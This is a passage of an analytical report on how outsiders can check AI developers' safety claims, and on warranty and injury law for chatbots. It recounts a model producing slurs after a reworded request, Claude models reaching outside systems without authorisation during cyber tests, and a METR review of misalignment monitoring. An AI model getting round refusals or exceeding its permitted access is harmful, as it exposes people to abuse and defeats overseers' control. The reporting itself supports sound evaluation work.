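The contradicted claim about bias is the hardest of the six to judge. It concerns Claude Opus 4.8's results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people. Anthropic wrote that the model declines to answer some questions even when it has enough information, and that this makes it less informative but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs".

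The researchers tested that last clause by asking the model for racial slurs, which it refused to provide. When they altered the request, the model listed offensive terms for an ethnic group and described the list as possibly useful for education or content moderation. It did the same in four repeat runs. Moshood and colleagues accept that the claim comes from the BBQ results, but argue that its final clause applies to the model in general and that the list of slurs contradicts it.

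Their reading has some merit. The clause is in the present tense and doesn't include a limit such as "on this benchmark". Someone who saw it quoted in a sales presentation would probably read it as a description of the product. The developer chose the wording and could easily have added the limit.

In its original context, though, the sentence is better read narrowly. Grammatically, the habit of declining to answer is what "does not produce" unfair outputs, and the claim explains why a low score on one part of BBQ is not a sign of bias. Listing slurs in reply to a direct request is a different kind of failure, which BBQ does not measure. A reader who finds the sentence among the BBQ results should apply its scope condition, so the counterexample does not refute the claim. If Anthropic repeated the final clause alone in a launch post, the same counterexample would be a fair reply.

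Critics also need to limit their claims. Engineers who work on safety cases call anything that weakens or invalidates a safety claim a "defeater". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the operating context and the component to which each defeater applies, so that people don't ignore a failure or "incorrectly over-generalize" from it. The slur example is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 does not refuse consistently, but weak evidence about the BBQ result.

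### Unstated requirements

Some gaps in a system card are visible without any testing. According to a summary by Moshood and colleagues, Khuu and co-authors identified 74 claims in the GPT-5 system card and traced them to 22 implicit requirements, which are standards that the claims take for granted without stating. Khuu and co-authors drew diagrams linking the claims to the requirements and the evidence, which exposed gaps in both the requirements and the evidence.

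Specimen (a) has a gap of this kind. The developer reports a refusal rate for self-harm instructions, presumably because Model M is supposed to refuse them, but the system card does not specify how often it must do so. The 97% result may be a failure if the requirement is "nearly always", or a success if it is "more often than the last version". A reader cannot tell which it is.

Anyone who has the document can do this kind of analysis, and it works even on claims that no prompt can test. It shows where the developer's argument is incomplete, but not whether the model is safe. Readers also have to infer the missing requirements, so they may hold a developer to a standard it never adopted. Some AI laws require transparency reports, which give outsiders more text to analyse, though not necessarily the test records behind it.

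### Claims about what the developer found

To assess a developer's claim that "we found no evidence", outsiders need to know where the developer looked. Anthropic had to explain this publicly on July 30, 2026, when it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found the incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

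Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

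If Anthropic had written in July that it had found no fourth incident, that would have been true. No outsider could have disproved it by prompting a model, because the evidence was in the company's own files. The later search is much stronger evidence, although it still depends on whether the first scan picked out the right transcripts and whether Claude interpreted them correctly. Anthropic published enough detail about both stages for readers to see these limits, which a bare "we found no others" would have hidden.

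### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Expert reviewers can examine claims that can't be tested by prompting the model. In the August risk report, Anthropic supported its "low" rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models with eight main claims. These included that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely" and that its analysis of the possible threats is sufficient, neither of which anyone could confirm by sending the model a few thousand requests.

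Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

This difference affects how long the rating stays useful. If a model is safe because it follows its developer's intentions, a more capable model trained in the same way might also be safe. But if it is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR's reasoning would have given little support to anyone who used the July rating to judge a model released in November.

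The reviewers were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A "low" result is weak evidence of low risk if the method would probably have produced the same result at a higher level of risk. Based on some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

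Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

In May, METR (2026) had similarly separated the conclusion from the evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one, an error that readers of the public summary could not have noticed.

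In a review of this kind, experts can tell the public whether the reasoning holds up and whether the published version leaves out something important. They usually cannot establish that the underlying records are complete, because they rely on what the company gives them.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic changed METR's terms in the same month. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they supervise.

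Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls within them. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, lists customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

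METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much these terms allow. METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know that the gaps exist but still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

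Access also let METR compare a public claim with the private analysis behind it. In its public report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

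The public wording matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out how close that estimate was to the early warning threshold. The omission mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. Specimen (c), "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low", raises the same difficulty. An outsider can test Model M for years without learning whether its developer holds that belief or how doubtful its staff are, while someone with access to internal documents might find out quickly.

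Critics question whether METR is independent enough for this work. In September, before Anthropic announced the new terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not, because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke its authority. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges wrote that under the standards for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

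The end of the veto answers part of this criticism, and METR published disagreements with Anthropic in November. But the right to publish gives METR no power to stop a release or make the company collect better evidence. The comparison with bank examiners is weak on this point, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic has said it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence, with a target date of December 15.

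### Outside auditors

Other developers have also promised outside checks. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have a common standard to audit against.

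"Auditors or evaluators" covers two different jobs. An evaluator tests the model or judges the argument that it is safe, as METR does. An auditor normally checks whether a company followed its own rules and kept accurate records, as accountants do for a SOC 2 report. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a large consulting firm.

For specimen (a), an auditor with access to the test records could, unlike the university team, count the refusals, confirm the version and settings, and find out whether the developer had run other tests and left them out. The auditor could not judge whether a 97% refusal rate is good enough unless someone had first set a pass mark.

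## When is a safety statement a promise to the customer, and can the contract withdraw it?

To have a claim against the developer, a customer whose chatbot behaves worse than its system card suggested has to show that the card's statement became part of the deal and that nothing else in the deal withdrew it. In the United States, the rules on both points come mainly from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that every state except Louisiana has adopted.

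### How a statement becomes an express warranty

Under section 2-313 of the code, a seller's statement of fact, promise or description creates an express warranty if it becomes "part of the basis of the bargain". The same applies to a sample or model that the seller shows the buyer. Subsection (2) makes an exception for a statement that purports to be "merely the seller's opinion or commendation of the goods" (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-313*).

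A system card can both describe a product ("Model M at default settings") and state facts about it ("refused 970 of 1,000 requests"). The code's drafters wrote in their official comments, reproduced in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, that technical specifications can describe goods more exactly than ordinary language. They also expected a seller who shows a sample to have drawn it fairly. A developer that let customers try a more cautious version of a model than the one it later supplied might therefore have broken a warranty, even if it made no written claim.

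The phrase "basis of the bargain" replaced an older rule under which buyers had to prove they had relied on the seller's statement. According to the drafters' comments, a seller's statements of fact during a negotiation normally become part of the agreement, and a seller who wants to exclude one needs "clear affirmative proof". But the buyer usually must have known about the statement. In one case in the Hawaii legislature's notes, advertisements created no warranty because nothing showed that the buyer had read them or even knew they existed.

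That is a serious obstacle for AI customers who never open the system card. A school district that saved the card and cited it in its purchasing file would have a much better claim than one that found the card after something went wrong. A card that appears after the contract begins may still count if the parties can fairly regard it as part of the contract, since under the comments a later assurance can modify the deal without extra payment.

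A seller can also warrant someone else's statement. OregonLaws' *Express warranties by affirmation, promise, description, sample* summarises a 1977 decision, *Autzen v. Taylor Lumber Sales*, in which a seller created a warranty by bringing a third party's representation into the negotiations. A vendor that builds a study assistant on Model M and copies the developer's refusal figures into its sales slides could be warranting those figures itself.

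### How courts read safety claims

California's leading case, *Hauter v. Zogarts*, concerns the Golfing Gizmo, a toy with a golf ball on a cord anchored to two pegs in the ground. Its carton carried the words "Completely Safe Ball Will Not Hit Player." Fred Hauter, a 13-year-old beginner, hit under the ball, caught the cord with his club and pulled the ball into his own head, suffering brain damage. The jury sided with the defendants, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, and the state's supreme court agreed with the judge. Tobriner (1975) wrote for the court that the words on the carton stated a fact about the product and were not puffery.

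The defendants argued that they had meant "completely safe" only for a ball hit squarely. They never wrote down this limit and relied on a drawing of a golfer using the toy correctly. The court rejected the argument because the instructions showed that the makers expected beginners to hit the ball badly. Under the defendants' limit, the promise would have protected customers only on the rare occasions when they hit it well.

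A developer that advertised "Model M refuses requests for self-harm instructions" would face the same difficulty if it later argued that the claim covered only single requests in English at default settings. Chatbot users normally have long, rambling conversations, just as beginners at golf normally mis-hit balls. A developer that states the limit is in a much stronger position. Tobriner cited with approval a ruling about tires described as "safe" within stated limits. The court in that case treated the description as a statement of fact rather than an opinion, although the limits narrowed the promise.

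*Keith v. Buchanan* (Ochoa, 1985) shows how courts separate fact from opinion. Brian Keith bought a sailboat for $75,610 after reading brochures that called it "very seaworthy" and "a picture of sure-footed seaworthiness". The trial court considered these phrases opinion or praise. A California appeals court reversed that ruling, finding that the brochures had created an express warranty and that Keith did not have to prove he had relied on it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the boat was seaworthy.

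Ochoa listed three signs that a statement is an opinion: it lacks specifics, it is equivocal, or it reveals that the goods are experimental. AI documentation often shows all three. Risk ratings use words such as "low", companies write "we believe", and many describe their methods as immature. But Tobriner noted that sellers had learned to present factual claims as opinions and that courts had widened liability in response. He added that even an opinion can become a warranty if it forms part of the bargain. That goes further than subsection (2) seems to allow, and a developer's lawyer would cite the subsection.

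Two of Keith's friends, both experienced sailors, inspected the boat before he bought it. He kept the express warranty because they had never tested the boat in the water. But he lost a separate claim that the seller had impliedly promised a boat suited to his needs, because the trial court found that he had relied on his own experts to choose it. Similarly, a company that runs a two-week trial of a chatbot could keep its claim on the written refusal figures but find it harder to argue that it had relied on the developer to pick a suitable model.

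### What "as is" can and cannot remove

The law adds some warranties to a sale even if the seller never mentions quality. The implied warranty of merchantability requires a merchant's goods to be fit for their ordinary purposes. An implied warranty of fitness arises when the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. Sellers can exclude both fairly easily under section 2-316. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316* lets them do so with "as is", "with all faults" or similar words, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise.

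Express warranties are harder to remove. A court must read the warranty and the disclaimer as consistent if it reasonably can. If it can't, the disclaimer has no effect. The drafters reasoned that a contract is normally for the sale of something the seller has described, and that a buyer is unlikely to pay a real price for "a pseudo-obligation". Their comments on section 2-316, which the Hawaii State Legislature publishes, add that the rule protects buyers from unexpected disclaimers they never bargained for.

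So a seller cannot print "completely safe" on the carton and then withdraw the promise with "as is" in the small print. A scope condition avoids this problem because it is part of the promise from the start. When a developer writes "in pre-release tests at default settings", it makes no promise about other settings that a disclaimer would have to contradict. The scope condition in a system card gives the customer far more information than a disclaimer in capital letters in the terms of service, and it may also protect the developer better against a warranty claim.

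Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975, a company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product may not disclaim the implied warranties, although it can sometimes limit how long they last. The Act covers only tangible products, so it would probably apply to a talking toy that runs Model M but not to a chatbot subscription. A statement about performance counts as a written warranty only if it promises a specified level of performance over a specified period, and specimen (a) gives no period.

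### Merger clauses and limits on remedies

A developer can also try to keep the system card out of the contract with a merger clause, which states that the written contract is the whole agreement. Under section 2-202 of the code, neither side can then use an earlier statement to contradict the final written terms. If the parties intended those terms to be complete and exclusive, earlier statements cannot add to them either. The code makes its rule against disclaiming express warranties subject to section 2-202, so a merger clause may succeed where "as is" would fail, particularly between two businesses. It does not help a seller who committed fraud, and it cannot exclude a document that the contract refers to.

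Even if the warranty survives, the contract may limit what the customer can recover for a breach. The New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* (section 2-719) lets the parties restrict the buyer to a refund, repair or replacement. If that remedy fails to serve its "essential purpose", for example because the seller can't repair the goods, the buyer regains the ordinary remedies. Sellers may also exclude consequential damages, such as lost profits, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. The version from the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes presumes that it is unconscionable to exclude damages for personal injury from consumer goods, but doesn't presume this for commercial loss. Business customers, who are the most likely to have read a system card, therefore have the weakest protection.

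### Is hosted AI "goods"?

These rules all assume a sale of goods. American courts have often treated software on a disc or in a box as goods, but they have been more reluctant to do so when the customer only uses software that runs on the seller's computers. When a deal includes both goods and services, courts usually ask which is its main purpose. A company that pays for each request to a model through an API receives no copy of the model, so a court could easily call the arrangement a service.

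In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, however, OpenAI tells US federal agencies that its services are "commercial computer software". The label is meant to define the government's rights under procurement rules, but it doesn't settle how a state court would classify the same service for a school district.

If hosted AI is a service, the customer can still enforce a promise in the contract, but loses the implied warranty of merchantability and the benefit of the code's rules for making outside statements part of the contract. Service providers generally owe reasonable care rather than a particular result. In practice the customer may lose less than this suggests, because the code's drafters stated in their comments that they did not mean to stop courts from recognising warranties outside sales, and many courts apply the code's rules by analogy.

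People who download an open-weight model usually pay nothing, and a sale requires a price, so the download is usually not a sale. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 models in their sample used permissive open-source licenses, most often Apache 2.0, which supplies the work "as is". So for most of these models, the model card can inform people who download the model but is unlikely to create a warranty.

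### What the developers' contracts provide

Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's only performance warranty to business customers is that its services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", defined as "the documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier version of the contract, included much the same promise. A newer agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to online terms. Customers should check the warranty and the definition in the version they accepted.

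The definition doesn't mention system cards or trust center pages, but read literally it covers both, since each is a public document about the services. However, "documentation" in the software business usually means manuals and technical reference pages, and OpenAI uses the word that way elsewhere in the same agreement, where it refers customers to the documentation for their usage limits. A launch post fits that meaning even less well than a system card does. The question is close, but courts often interpret an unclear term against the company that wrote it, and OpenAI could have excluded these documents in a few words.

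Winning that argument would help the customer little, because a service "conforms" to a report of past tests if the report is accurate and the service is the one it describes. OpenAI also disclaims all liability for anything it labels "beta", "preview" or "early access", so a customer who adopts a new model under one of those labels has no warranty to enforce.

Anthropic makes no comparable promise. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, it warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It defines the services to include its "documentation" and supplies them "as is", so the documentation is part of what the customer buys, not a standard the product must meet. The merger clause lists several documents that belong to the agreement, including the usage policy and the pricing page, but no system card. Under another clause, neither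 party counts as the drafter, which is meant to stop a court from interpreting unclear terms against Anthropic.

| | OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Anthropic, commercial | OpenAI, consumer (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about performance | Services will materially match the "Documentation" | None | None |
| "As is" | Yes, apart from that promise | Yes | Yes |
| Most a customer can recover | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous 12 months | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
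| Lost profits | Excluded, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct and some other breaches | Excluded, except under the indemnities | Excluded |
| Merger clause | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration | Arbitration, with 30 days to opt out |

The consumer column comes from OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT users outside Europe. Under these terms, a person who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240. OpenAI acknowledges there that some states and countries do not allow such limits. ConductAtlas reports that the 2026 agreement for businesses keeps the 12-month cap.

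OpenAI makes stronger promises about security than about what its models tell people. In the May 2025 agreement, it promises to follow a published list of security measures, and if it breaks that promise, the customer can claim lost profits up to the 12-month cap. It also agrees to supply its latest audit reports on request. Trust center documents have a clearer place in the contract than system cards do, but, as with the SOC 2 report in the school district's file, they mostly concern data protection.

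Both developers send most disputes to private arbitrators, so courts may take years to decide whether a system card is "documentation". An arbitrator could decide much sooner, but other customers might never learn of the decision.

### Public statements under EU law

European consumers have a much stronger position. The EU's Digital Content Directive (2019/770) applies to digital services as well as digital content, so the American debate about goods does not arise. It covers consumers who pay and, in most cases, those who provide personal data instead. It does not cover businesses or public bodies such as school districts unless a member state has extended the rules to them.

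Article 8 requires a digital service to have the qualities and performance that are normal for services of its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect. In deciding what is reasonable, a court considers public statements by the trader and by companies earlier in the supply chain, particularly those in advertising and labelling. If a Dublin company sells a study assistant built on Model M, the developer's statements about the model can therefore help determine what the company owes its subscribers.

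A public statement binds the trader unless the trader can show one of three things: that it did not know of the statement and could not reasonably have known, that the statement had been corrected by the time of the contract in the same way it was made or a comparable way, or that the statement could not have influenced the consumer's decision. The third rule reverses the position in the Hawaii case about unread advertisements, because the trader has to prove that the statement made no difference.

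An "as is" clause does not remove these requirements. The trader must tell the consumer specifically that a particular characteristic falls short of the normal standard, and the consumer must accept that expressly and separately from the other terms, for example by ticking a separate box. A statement such as "This assistant sometimes gives instructions for self-harm when a student asks for them" might satisfy the rule, but few companies would want to show it to customers at sign-up.

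If the service falls short, the consumer can demand that the trader fix it. If that fails, the consumer can get a price reduction or end the contract. The directive leaves compensation for other losses to national law. The trader therefore risks little directly on a subscription of €20 a month, although a defect affecting every subscriber could become expensive.

Article 8 has no separate exception for opinions, but its standard is what a consumer can reasonably expect. A vague statement raises expectations less than a specific one, and an honest scope condition should lower them if consumers notice it. The American research on "up to" claims found that consumers often don't notice such conditions.

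### Careless statements outside the contract

A customer whose contract contains no useful warranty may sue for negligent misrepresentation instead. Broadly, the customer must show that the company carelessly gave false information and that the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Many US states restrict these claims when the parties have a contract, so that customers cannot use them to escape limits they agreed to.

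In the best-known chatbot case, Canada's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

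The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and this case was an easy one because the airline's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares. But the decision suggests that a company may not always be able to rely on an accurate page elsewhere to correct a misleading answer. A developer could have a similar problem if a customer reasonably relied on an exaggerated launch post, even if the system card was careful.

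A pending American case goes further, because it concerns a chatbot's advice about matters outside the company's own business. The owner of a California bridal design business sued OpenAI on July 7, 2026, in *Craddock v. OpenAI* (Daily Journal, *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, 2026). She alleges that she bought a premium subscription for help with strategy and documents, and that ChatGPT drafted incomplete confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. She also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant and failed to warn her that its advice was unreliable. Her suit includes claims under California and Colorado consumer protection laws.

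Her contract claim is more unusual. She says that during a five-hour session that began at midnight, she asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. It replied with what it called a binding electronic signature, and she argues that this should bind OpenAI.

No court has tested these allegations. The contract claim looks weak, since a user can get a chatbot to agree to almost anything and OpenAI never authorised ChatGPT to sign contracts. In its current consumer terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat output as "a substitute for professional advice" and includes a merger clause. The misrepresentation claims are more serious because they rest on how the company itself presented the product. Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that one key issue would be whether the product carried sufficient warnings.

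A careless error in a system card would be easier to sue over than bad legal advice, because the developer is describing its own product, alone holds the test records, and publishes the figures for people to use. The customer would still have to prove reliance and a financial loss, and the liability cap might apply. Anthropic's cap expressly covers negligence.

### What a buyer could recover for each specimen

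Suppose a company pays the developer of Model M $60,000 over a year and builds a study assistant on the model. The company read the system card before signing. Its students then receive self-harm instructions more often than it expected, so it spends $15,000 on an extra filter and loses a school contract that would have earned it $200,000 in profit. California law governs the agreement, as it does for most American customers of OpenAI and Anthropic. (Different rules apply to the students themselves if they come to harm.)

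Specimen (a)'s count of 970 refusals in 1,000 requests would be false if the true count was 900. Under a contract like OpenAI's, and on the broad reading of "documentation", the customer could probably recover the difference in value between the model it got and the model described. The cost of the filter is a reasonable measure of that difference. The customer could not recover the $200,000 unless the developer had been grossly negligent or had deliberately falsified the count, in which case neither OpenAI's exclusion nor its cap would apply.

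Under a contract like Anthropic's, the customer would have no warranty to sue on and would need to prove misrepresentation. If the developer had been careless, the customer could recover at most $60,000 and none of its lost profit. California law does not let the developer contract out of liability for its own fraud, so it could still owe the full amount if it knew the count was false.

If the count was accurate and the model does worse with real students, the company probably recovers nothing. It could argue that nobody buys a model for its past test results, so the figure implied similar future performance. That argument is commercially fair, and *Hauter* supports it insofar as the court asked what the consumer reasonably believed. But the sentence here opens by stating its limit in plain words, whereas the Gizmo's makers had only a drawing. The company's best chance would be to show that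 the developer supplied a materially different version under the same name, because the product would then no longer match its description.

The company would do worse with (b), "In 300 test conversations we saw no case in which it encouraged self-harm." That statement would still be true even if the model had encouraged self-harm in conversations with several of the company's students. The company would need proof that the testers had seen a case and left it out. It would be much better off if a sales representative had shortened the claim to "Model M never encourages self-harm" and the signed order had included that sentence. Like "Ball Will Not Hit Player", it is a promise that a single case would break.

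For (c), "We believe the risk of serious harm to users is low", the company would almost certainly recover nothing for breach of warranty. The claim is vague and equivocal, which are two of Ochoa's signs of an opinion. It also describes only the developer's belief, and a service can't conform or fail to conform to a belief. If internal records showed that the developer had thought the risk was high, the company could sue for fraud, but it would first have to persuade an arbitrator to order the developer to produce them.

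## Does a limited claim or a warning reduce liability when someone is hurt?

A scope condition can defeat a customer's warranty claim because a warranty covers only what the seller promised. It is much less effective against a claim by someone the product has injured, which depends on whether the product was reasonably safe and whether the seller warned of its dangers. A seller cannot settle either question by limiting what it promises. A warning can still reduce or defeat the injury claim, but only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

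### Routes to liability

Injury law in the United States varies by state. Courts often draw on the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. An injured person usually brings several kinds of legal claim at once.

In a design defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the seller should have built the product differently. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. California courts also accept a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

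A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the seller knew about or could have discovered. The plaintiff must show that the seller didn't give a reasonable warning and that one would probably have prevented the injury.

Negligence concerns the seller's conduct, such as rushed testing or ignored complaints. It matters particularly for AI because it applies to services as well as products.

The last route is misrepresentation, where the wording of a safety claim matters most. Under section 402B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a seller who misstates an important fact about a product to the public is liable for physical harm to a consumer who justifiably relied on it. This applies even if the seller was honest and careful, and even if the consumer bought the product from someone else. Section 9 of the 1998 Restatement sets out much the same rule and does not require a defect.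 The makers of the Golfing Gizmo lost on misrepresentation as well as on warranty. A plaintiff has a much weaker misrepresentation claim if the statement was true and clearly limited.

### Why a contract cannot remove the claim

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a manufacturer could often avoid paying for injuries by citing its contract with the injured person, or the lack of one. Courts removed these defenses in stages.

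In *Baxter v. Ford Motor Co.* (1932), a driver in Washington state lost an eye when a pebble broke his windshield, which Ford's printed material had described as shatterproof. Baxter had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Ford, but the state's supreme court held that he could sue Ford over the description. An ordinary buyer could not test the glass and had to rely on what the manufacturer said about it.

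In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's supreme court refused to enforce small print that limited a car buyer's remedy to replacing faulty parts. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen, and the steering failed ten days later while she was driving. Nearly every American carmaker used the same form, so buyers could not get better terms elsewhere. The court let Helen Henningsen sue, although she had signed nothing.

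Three years later, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, the California Supreme Court stopped relying on warranty for such cases. A power tool had thrown a piece of wood at William Greenman's head, and the manufacturer argued that he had notified it of his warranty claim too late. The court held the manufacturer strictly liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, where the terms of a sale do not apply. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer may not "define the scope of its own responsibility for defective products".

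The modern rule, stated in section 18 of the 1998 Restatement, is that disclaimers, waivers and limits on remedies do not bar or reduce a valid product liability claim for harm to people from a new product. If ChatGPT is a product, the liability cap in OpenAI's consumer terms, which is at least $100, would not limit what an injured user could recover for a defect. If it is a service, the answer is less certain, because courts sometimes enforce waivers of liability for ordinary negligence, such as those gyms use. They are much less willing to enforce waivers for gross negligence.

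### What a warning can still do

A warning gives people information they can use to avoid the harm, while a disclaimer such as "use at your own risk" does not. For example, a parent who reads that a chatbot's safeguards weaken in long conversations can set a time limit.

The seller normally has to warn the person who uses the product. Prescription drugs are the main exception, since the manufacturer can usually warn the doctor instead. Makers of other products may rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning only where that is reasonable, which depends on how serious the danger is and how easily they could reach users directly. A developer that discloses a danger in its system card and relies on app makers to warn users would have to defend that choice. Leaving the warning out of its own app would be hard to defend, because an on-screen message costs almost nothing.

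A seller's other statements can cancel out a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), California's supreme court upheld a verdict against a drug company. The company had warned doctors about an antibiotic's dangers but promoted the drug so heavily that they could discount the warnings. A developer that publishes a careful system card but enthusiastically promotes the model in a launch post could face the same argument.

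Even a good warning doesn't excuse a design that the seller could reasonably have made safer. The 1965 Restatement suggested that a seller could assume users would read and follow a warning, and that a product that was safe if they did so was not defective. Under the 1998 version, however, a seller that can reasonably design a danger out of a product must do so instead of leaving a significant risk and warning about it. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a tire to a rim of the wrong size, despite a prominent label showing what could happen, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available, and treated the label as one factor for the jury to consider.

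This rule exists because people forget warnings, misread them or are too distracted to follow them. The consumer research on disclaimers suggests that many people never take them in. Someone in a mental health crisis is even less likely to act on a warning.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Section 18 and strict liability apply only to products. The best-known ruling on whether a chatbot app is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to chatbots that play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, its founders and Google, and in May 2025 the court allowed most of her claims to proceed.

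The developer argued that its app was a service. The court noted that judges generally do not treat ideas, words and images as products, and had split over whether virtual platforms such as social media sites are products. It therefore treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia complained of defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her complaints about the design included the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The court reasoned that the alleged design defects had made possible the conversations that may have caused the final harm.

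That line will be hard to draw, because a developer can describe almost any harmful answer as words, while a plaintiff can attribute it to a design choice, such as training a model to agree with its users. The developer in this case also argued that the First Amendment protects chatbot output, but the court was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

The Middle District of Florida explained that a plaintiff who never read a product's warning label usually cannot show that better wording would have prevented the injury. A developer might use this rule against users who click past every notice. But Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the court did not require her to show a history of heeding warnings.

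The ruling assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties later settled, so no jury or appeals court considered them. Other judges may disagree. A California state judge held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products for this purpose, although the plaintiffs could still sue for negligence. Most of the private injury suits against OpenAI are in California's state courts.

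### The suits against OpenAI

The best known of these lawsuits is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Adam Raine's parents filed in August 2025 after he died by suicide at 16. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

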